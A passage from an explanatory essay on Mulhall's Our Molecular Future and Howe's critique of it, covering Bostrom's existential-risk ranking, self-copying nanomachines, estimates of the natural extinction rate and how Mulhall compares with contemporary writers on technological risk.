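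But the same arithmetic weakens the case for hurrying. If the giant tsunami comes once in 10,000 years, the chance of one striking during a 50-year delay in building a defense is only about 0.5 percent. Waiting could be worthwhile if engineers used the time to make a dangerous technology much safer. Mulhall's argument is therefore stronger against giving up a technology forever than against developing it slowly.

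### Howe's objection and Bostrom's ranking

Mulhall opened the disaster half of his book with Bostrom's ranking of existential risks, but Howe thought he had failed to notice what was in it. According to Howe, the ranking puts natural calamities at the very bottom and omits earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis. The "misuse of nanotechnology" is at the top, yet Mulhall gave it hardly any space.

Bostrom's main list covers sudden disasters that could cause human extinction. He put them roughly in order of probability, starting with the most likely:

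1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (gray goo)
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as an accident in a particle accelerator
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
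11. Runaway global warming

Howe's account is nearly right. Bostrom put runaway warming, which he linked to the release of greenhouse gases, in last place, with the two clearly natural hazards just above it. He considered supervolcanoes but left them out because they seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. He described even the worst earthquakes, eruptions and epidemics of the past as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole.

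Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he expected attack to be easier than defense. A destructive self-copying machine seemed much simpler to develop than a worldwide system for stopping one, so the weapon would probably exist for some time before the defense did. Governments would also find the technology hard to regulate, since it needs no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. He added that rival states with nanotechnology might rush to arm themselves and have strong reasons to strike first.

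Bostrom's ranking is a set of informed guesses, offered as a basis for discussion. He did not calculate a probability for each entry, so the ranking cannot prove that Mulhall chose the wrong hazards. But a writer who cites a ranking and then concentrates on its lowest entries, or on hazards missing from it, should explain why. Mulhall did address risky technologies, and according to Bezold's abstract he proposed principles for developing them.

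One possible reason is that Bostrom's paper counts permanent ruin, as well as extinction, as an existential risk. Bostrom suggested that a collapsed civilization might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations would have used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. An enormous eruption might therefore do lasting harm without killing everyone. Bostrom thought this much less likely than sudden extinction, but it would have given Mulhall a way to connect volcanic eruptions to the ranking.

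### The Californian eruption

The book's most ambitious defense against natural disaster shows why Howe was worried. In Mulhall's story of the future, a huge eruption begins in California, bringing earthquakes, tsunamis and a stifling plume of dust. People turn the eruption into a "dud" with self-copying machines, which multiply by the trillions through the crust, the oceans and the atmosphere, feeding on the molecules there.

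Howe granted that it might be possible to keep such machines from running out of control, and that if any emergency justified using them, this one did. But Howe objected to the kind of society that would have them ready. If self-copying machines were commonplace, a great many people would work on their designs, and any of these people could carelessly or maliciously introduce a flaw that turned a machine into "a fatal cancer of the biosphere."

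Small risks from individuals add up, as the risks of rare disasters do. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could design such machines and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a deadly one. The chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year is about 63 percent. The real numbers could be far smaller, but the example shows why it isn't enough for almost everyone to be careful.

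Mulhall's 2005 interview with Art Bell gives some support to Howe's point. Mulhall contrasted nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, which need vast amounts of energy and infrastructure. According to the Art Bell Archive's summary, he said two or three talented people in a very small room could develop nanotechnology. He was describing how quickly the field could move, but the same conditions would make it hard to police.

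Bostrom listed several ways to prevent an accident. Engineers could avoid self-copying, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Mulhall's volcano machines rule out the first three because they copy themselves in the open and consume whatever is there. Engineers could still use the fourth, but it protects against random errors, not against someone who deliberately designs a harmful machine.

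The plan also conflicts with a rule proposed by the institute Mulhall supported, because the volcano machines could copy themselves in a natural environment. Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* describes an ethical guideline under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical entities with that ability.

Mulhall had an answer to the fear of gray goo, though not to deliberate misuse. In July 2002 he told Bell that self-copying machines could, in theory, consume the world in weeks, but he cited the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who had argued that resistance from the biological environment would limit a runaway swarm. This is reassuring about accidents, but if living things can hold back a runaway swarm, they might also hold back the eruption plan's helpful machines as they spread through the oceans.

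McGuire's book about surviving natural disasters discusses "robot excavators" that would relieve the pressure in a volcano, according to Labyrinth Books' *Surviving Armageddon*. That idea is also speculative, but an excavator does not have to reproduce. Howe's objection therefore applies to the most dramatic of Mulhall's defenses, but not to his tsunami warning system, evacuation tunnels or robotic work crews.

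### Extinction and large losses

Mulhall and Howe were partly concerned with different kinds of harm. A disaster can kill hundreds of thousands of people without affecting whether the species survives. Howe asked mainly which risks could end humanity, while much of Mulhall's book is about events that would wreck cities and coastlines.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how high the natural risk of extinction could be. They used the fact that humans have already survived for at least 200,000 years, rather than adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on, since any such list might miss something. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A high rate would make such long survival extremely unlikely, so they could rule it out.

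For their most cautious bound, they excluded rates that would make 200,000 years of survival about a million times less likely than a negligible rate would. For a less cautious one, they excluded rates that would make it ten times less likely. They also applied the second test to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old. Multiplying the yearly limits by 100 gives a close approximation to the limits per century:

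| Survival record | Confidence | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Near certainty | Below 1 in 14,000 | Below about 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Modest | Below 1 in 87,000 | Below about 0.11% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | Modest | Below 1 in 870,000 | Below about 0.011% |

Survivorship bias could distort this calculation, because no one could have done it if humans had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species might need before it could study its own past. In the simplest, the bias raised the limits by less than a factor of two. It became severe only if early humans had almost no chance of developing science sooner than they did, which the researchers found implausible.

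The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 26, 2004, killed about 230,000 people. That was a terrible loss, but it was only about one in 28,000 of the people then alive, and it brought humanity no closer to extinction. Humanity also survived a much larger disaster about 74,000 years ago, the most severe eruption of the past two million years. Researchers still argue about how badly it affected the human population, but archaeological evidence shows that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

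Both kinds of harm can be measured in expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 0.011 percent chance of extinction per century amounts to about 900,000 expected deaths, roughly four times the toll of the 2004 tsunami. The second limit in the table would give about ten times as many. Both figures are ceilings, and the true risk may be much lower. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore has good reason to care about ordinary disasters, several of which killed hundreds of thousands of people in the 20th century.

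Counting future people changes the result, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this might justify spending money to reduce even the small natural risks. They added that, with limited resources, people might do better to concentrate on the larger human-made risks, which is close to Howe's position.

The tsunami also supports the most modest part of Mulhall's program, the ocean-floor warning system he had described on Coast to Coast AM nearly two years earlier. The Indian Ocean had no such system in 2004, and the waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, long enough for a warning to save many lives. Building the system would not have required molecular machines. Howe's review, also dated December 2004, does not mention the disaster and may have appeared before it.

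Mulhall did not always separate the risk to the human species from the number of people killed. Publishers Weekly understood him to be describing the most pressing threats to the species, including collisions like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. Howe had the better argument about threats to the species. Mulhall could more easily have defended a case based on how many people tsunamis and earthquakes kill.

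### What the past cannot show about new technology

The limits inferred from humanity's long survival apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. They don't cover nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or self-copying machines, because nobody was exposed to these for most of those 200,000 years. Human activity can also make a natural danger worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or air travel might spread a disease that once would have stayed in one region.

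Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to suggest how much larger human-made risks could be than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war that year at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower estimate implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious yearly limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and the researchers acknowledged that estimates of human-made risks are far more speculative.

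The calculation is harder still for molecular machines, since nobody has built the kind that Howe feared. Because natural risk is low, even a small chance of these machines causing extinction could be greater than the natural risk they were supposed to reduce, though this does not show that they would be dangerous. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, gives a reason not to overestimate the risk of extinction, since a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a very wide range of environments. Howe reasonably claimed that technological risk is growing and accelerating, but gave no figures.

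### Mulhall among his contemporaries

Most well-known writers on technological risk around this time worried about technology first. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set off much of the debate. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and traced his unease to a chance meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-copying technologies. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

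Mulhall was closer to Kurzweil. He told Bell in 2005 that the work was under way in Toronto, Oxford, Berkeley and Silicon Valley, and that stopping it would mean shutting down the military. He also argued that giving up a technology means giving up whatever protection it could have provided, which Joy needed to answer. Neither point fully addresses Howe's objection, because he opposed a society full of replicators but had not proposed a ban.

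Biotechnology produced a similar dispute in 2002. Francis Fukuyama feared that it would alter human nature and wanted elected governments to regulate it, according to Complete Review's *Our Posthuman Future*. Gregory Stock, who directed a program on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought nobody could stop the genetic enhancement of children. He warned that bans might backfire, because the rich would go to permissive countries and the species would split into enhanced and unenhanced people, according to Kirkus Reviews (2002).

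Bill McKibben took a more restrictive view in *Enough*. He argued that people should choose not to pursue certain goals because reaching them would destroy the meaning of life, and he also raised the possibility of gray goo. Kirkus Reviews (2003) found the book provocative but suggested that natural limits might make the changes he feared less likely than he thought.

| Work | Main danger | Main remedy |
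|---|---|---|
| Joy, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) | Self-copying technologies | Give up research on them |
| Mulhall, *Our Molecular Future* (2002) | Extreme natural events | Molecular machines and other new technology |
| Fukuyama, *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) | Biotechnology that alters human nature | Government regulation |
| Stock, *Redesigning Humans* (2002) | Unsafe enhancement, and bans that backfire | Testing and oversight |
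| Rees, *Our Final Hour* (2003) | Terror, error and environmental disaster | Restraint and closer oversight of risky research |
| McKibben, *Enough* (2003) | Loss of human meaning | Choosing to stop |
| Posner, *Catastrophe* (2004) | Neglected catastrophes, both natural and human-made | Cost-benefit analysis and stronger public policy |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Misuse of self-copying technologies | Faster work on defenses, with narrow limits on research |

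Mulhall is the only one of the eight who treated nature as the main danger and new technology as the main remedy. Richard Posner, a federal judge, came closest in subject, discussing asteroid impacts alongside bioterrorism and climate change. But under Posner's method, Mulhall would have had to compare the cost of each defense with the probability and size of the loss it prevented. A tsunami warning system might pass that test easily, but for the volcano machines he would also have had to weigh the risk of a worldwide accident.

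The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the 21st century, mainly because of what people might do. In a later preface, he wrote that the worst threats came from nature for most of history, but that a single species can now determine the future of the whole biosphere. Mulhall thought natural threats still deserved more attention.

### Attention in the press

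Fukuyama's book received far more coverage than Mulhall's. Complete Review lists 26 reviews of it from 2002, in publications including *The New York Times Book Review*, *The Economist*, *Scientific American* and *Die Zeit*, while only two full reviews of *Our Molecular Future* are known. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the website set out to collect reviews of Fukuyama and no similar collection for Mulhall has turned up, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

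Critics disagreed about Fukuyama's book, so better reviews do not explain the difference either. One predicted that it might be the most important book of the year, and another called it "trite and dull." Daniel Kevles, in *Scientific American*, found it repetitious but thought its arguments carried the reader along anyway. *Publishers Weekly* had also found Mulhall's book repetitious. Fukuyama was already famous for *The End of History and the Last Man* and had just joined the President's Council on Bioethics, while Congress was debating cloning. Mulhall was less well known, and no bill before Congress had made his subject news.

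Bortz's *Reviews by Date*, an index of one science writer's reviews, lists the books by Stock and Rees but not Mulhall's. It also omits Fukuyama's, so the absence of Mulhall's book means little.

These writers covered similar subjects, but that does not show that they influenced one another. Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together two years before Mulhall's GRAIN, but other futurists did the same, and Mulhall could have got the idea from any of them. Fukuyama's and Stock's books came out in the same spring as the earliest date given for Mulhall's, too soon for either to have drawn on it. Rees, McKibben, Posner and Kurzweil could have read Mulhall's book before finishing theirs, but there is no known evidence that any of them did.
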